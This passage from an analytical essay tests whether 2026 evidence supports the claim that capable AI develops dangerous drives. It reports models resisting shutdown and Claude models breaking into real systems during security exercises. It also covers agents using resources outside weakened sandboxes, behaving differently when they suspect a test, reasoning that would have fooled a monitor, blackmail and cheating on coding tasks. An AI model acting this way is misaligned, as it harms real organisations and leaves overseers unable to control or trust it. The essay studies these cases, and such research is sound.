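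Flawed rewards can explain the shutdown results even if the models have no wish to survive. If training mostly rewards finished tasks, a model may learn to finish them even after a notice that the computer is about to shut down. In that case, a clear instruction should change its behavior, because training also rewarded following instructions. Such an instruction nearly eliminated the behavior in two of the three models, but not in Grok 4.

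Omohundro could call such an instruction a precaution, so these tests don't refute his claim. But a drive that one sentence can remove is much less dangerous than the one in the classic argument. I think these tests are close to the first example of the scoring rule, where a correct prediction raises confidence from 50 to about 60 percent.

### Break-ins during security tests

The events of 2026 affected real organizations, which makes them harder to dismiss as fiction. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find hidden data on a simulated network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

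The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their environment was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they were given. If a model had only mistaken a real network for a simulated one, better evidence that the network was real should have stopped it.

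The three models that Anthropic studied in depth responded differently. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm as the evidence grew stronger, but it generally carried on until the researchers made the evidence unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

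"It wants the flag" describes all three models well and would have predicted that they would persist for many hours, so the concept of wanting, in Soares's behaviorist sense, succeeds here. But we can't tell from this description what would make each model stop, and the three were quite different in that respect.

The break-ins also resemble Omohundro's chess robot, which invades other machines to help it win, but less closely than it seems, because the exercise itself consisted of breaking into a machine. A model that followed its instructions but misjudged their limits would have done much the same thing, so the break-ins were also fairly likely under this rival explanation.

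The explanations differ more in what else they predict. An AI with a lasting aim of its own would have reason to depart from the exercise, protect itself or hide what it had done. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Some of the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

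Anthropic instead describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Recklessness fits the record better than a drive for power does, but it isn't a complete alternative to the pessimists' view, because it is close to what Soares meant by continuing past obstacles. The important difference is that the models were pursuing a task people had assigned.

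Two other findings make the absence of concealment less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's monitoring programs to classify the network as simulated, so the program would have missed the incident. Neither finding shows an intention to deceive, but monitoring can fail without one.

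Other reports suggest these were not isolated events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 percent) and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from other evaluations and from the company's own work. These include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

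In response, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the next models.

Flawed rewards are a plausible cause of all this, but Anthropic could not confirm it. Its researchers found biased reasoning in records from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on. It became less common when they added more training situations designed to teach good behavior.

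### Better agents that misused less

The clearest test of Soares's second claim is whether agents that get better at tasks also get worse at respecting limits. Tests with weakened sandboxes come close to measuring this. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately flawed sandboxes and placed something useful outside. They ran the flawed sandboxes inside a secure one so that nothing real was at risk.

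A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, describes the design, which had 26 flawed environments and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts added urgency or told the model to search widely, but none asked or permitted it to leave the sandbox. The researchers recorded separately whether a model reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so without a reasonable justification.

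The table combines the rates for unjustified use with figures that Pogorelec reported two weeks earlier. The earlier figures cover any use of outside files or credentials and may come from a slightly different version of the test.

| Model | Used something from outside | Used it without justification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
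| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 was also better at difficult computer work. It rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, and Anthropic considers it the company's most capable model for security engineering. If skill at getting past obstacles automatically made a model treat rules as obstacles, its rate of misuse should have gone up.

The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They kept exploring and could still find a way out, but they mostly did not use what they found. This is among the most direct measurements showing that persistence can occur without disobedience, and it counts against the strong form of Soares's claim.

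Instructions also made a large difference. According to 杨, models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. Adding two other safeguards reduced unjustified use to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. Even Mythos 5, the most reckless model, nearly always stayed within limits when its developers stated them clearly and checked its actions.

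A critical review posted under Soares's essay had described how this could happen. The reviewer accepted that success at long tasks and want-like behavior are two descriptions of the same thing. But the reviewer thought that, in principle, an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and that the second want could win when they conflict. The reviewer complained that the essay never discussed this possibility.

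#### Suspicion of being tested

The main reason for doubt is that the models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's figures. Researchers used tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. They found this in 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

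As a rough calculation, suppose suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, the same share as in the audits, and that the model never used anything from outside in those scenarios. Its overall rate of 3.1 percent would then mean that it used something from outside in about 5.4 percent of the rest (3.1 ÷ 0.57), still far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5. Suspicion would need to have affected its choices in about 92 percent of scenarios to explain the whole difference.

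That is possible. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, and the two figures come from different tests. Still, they give a pessimist some reason to doubt that the improvement would carry over to a situation the model recognized as real.

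Replications of the break-ins support the same conclusion as the sandbox tests and have the same weakness. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

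### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

Barnett and colleagues made their case before any of the 2026 results. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares have always described new evidence as compatible with their theory, and that the theory therefore explains results only after the fact. Their essay examines the six kinds of evidence that the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers for "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

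They reply that all of this behavior is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people flatter and blackmail one another. They argue that a theory of "human drives" would therefore explain the evidence better.

This is a good challenge to the word "alien", but the replacement is also very flexible. People have done nearly every harmful thing that an AI can do with language, so unless Barnett and colleagues say which behavior their theory excludes, it can explain almost anything after the fact. The theory might predict that an AI that breaks into a computer will try to hide the break-in, as human intruders usually do. Anthropic found no such attempt in its four incidents. That fits better with reckless pursuit of an assigned task than with human drives or an AI protecting a secret aim.

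A critic of Yudkowsky in another discussion had a better claim to have made a prediction. He said his model had implied, well in advance, that AI trained on human thoughts would share many human biases and quirks. Someone objected that a system can learn to predict human errors without making them in the way people do. This objection also applies to blackmail, since an AI can act like a frightened employee without having anything like fear.

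S.K., who replied to the essay point by point, offered an example that seems less human. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and S.K. thinks some Claude models are also fascinated by them. S.K. also argued that an AI with human drives would be little comfort, since aligning it might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. Another reader similarly argued that any one human who became superintelligent would be dangerous because people want different things. Both seem right that a familiar motive can be dangerous, but relying on this point means giving up the claim that the motives are alien, and it would take a separate argument to show that catastrophe is nearly certain.

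Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI every day, yet developers rarely if ever catch it planning to kill everyone. Pessimists explain this by saying that a friendly manner is no evidence of friendly motives, which Barnett and colleagues compare to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. S.K. answers that no current AI can take over or survive on its own, so it would gain nothing by trying.

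Under the scoring rule, the absence of visible plots so far seems to be weak evidence for either side. Suppose a pessimist gave a 95 percent chance that we would see no plots yet, because the systems are too weak, and an optimist gave 99.9 percent. Someone who started at even odds between them should move only to about 51 percent for the optimist. A coworker's cookies are different because we have long experience of coworkers who could have poisoned people and didn't.

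Their strongest prediction is that AI will pass through a long period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can, and that developers will find and correct problems during this period. The events of 2026 fit this well. Models caused real harm, Anthropic identified the behavior, and later models did it less. The fit isn't perfect, because Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

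Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares answered that weaker models are irrelevant because the danger lies in the first system that could win a conflict with humanity. This reply is consistent with what the two have always said. It also means that on this point their theory makes no testable prediction about earlier models. One commenter defended that position by arguing that a sound logical argument doesn't need an experiment. The argument's logic doesn't need one, but its premises about what training produces are empirical.

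Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. This failure is more serious than the one about neural networks, because it bears on the claim that training gives AI the wrong goals. In reply to Barnett and colleagues, S.K. said that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why good enough goals have been fairly easy to produce so far.

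### A bet that needed no definition

In 2023 a commenter on Soares's essay asked him for falsifiable predictions and offered two. The commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85 percent chance that AI could do it while remaining about as "tool-like" as GPT-4. The chance of both was therefore roughly 60 percent.

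The second prediction is the one that would have tested Soares's link, but the commenter admitted to not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way both sides would accept. Another participant said this was nearly the whole disagreement, and that people were many scientific discoveries away from stating it precisely. The participant compared it to the difference between living and nonliving things.

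The commenter answered that a bet didn't need a formal boundary. Two people could agree on a judge and call the bet off if the result was unclear, or they could ask a random group of AI researchers to rate how much each system seemed to want things. The commenter added that if Soares could already see that GPT models weren't very "want-y", he must have been judging by something other people could look for too.

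That answer seems right, and it requires no more of pessimists than their own defense of informal concepts does. People who can recognize fire without a theory of combustion can also predict whether a building will burn. The agents of 2026 would be good subjects for such a panel. Its members could rate how strongly each agent pursued its task and then predict which agents would stop when told to.
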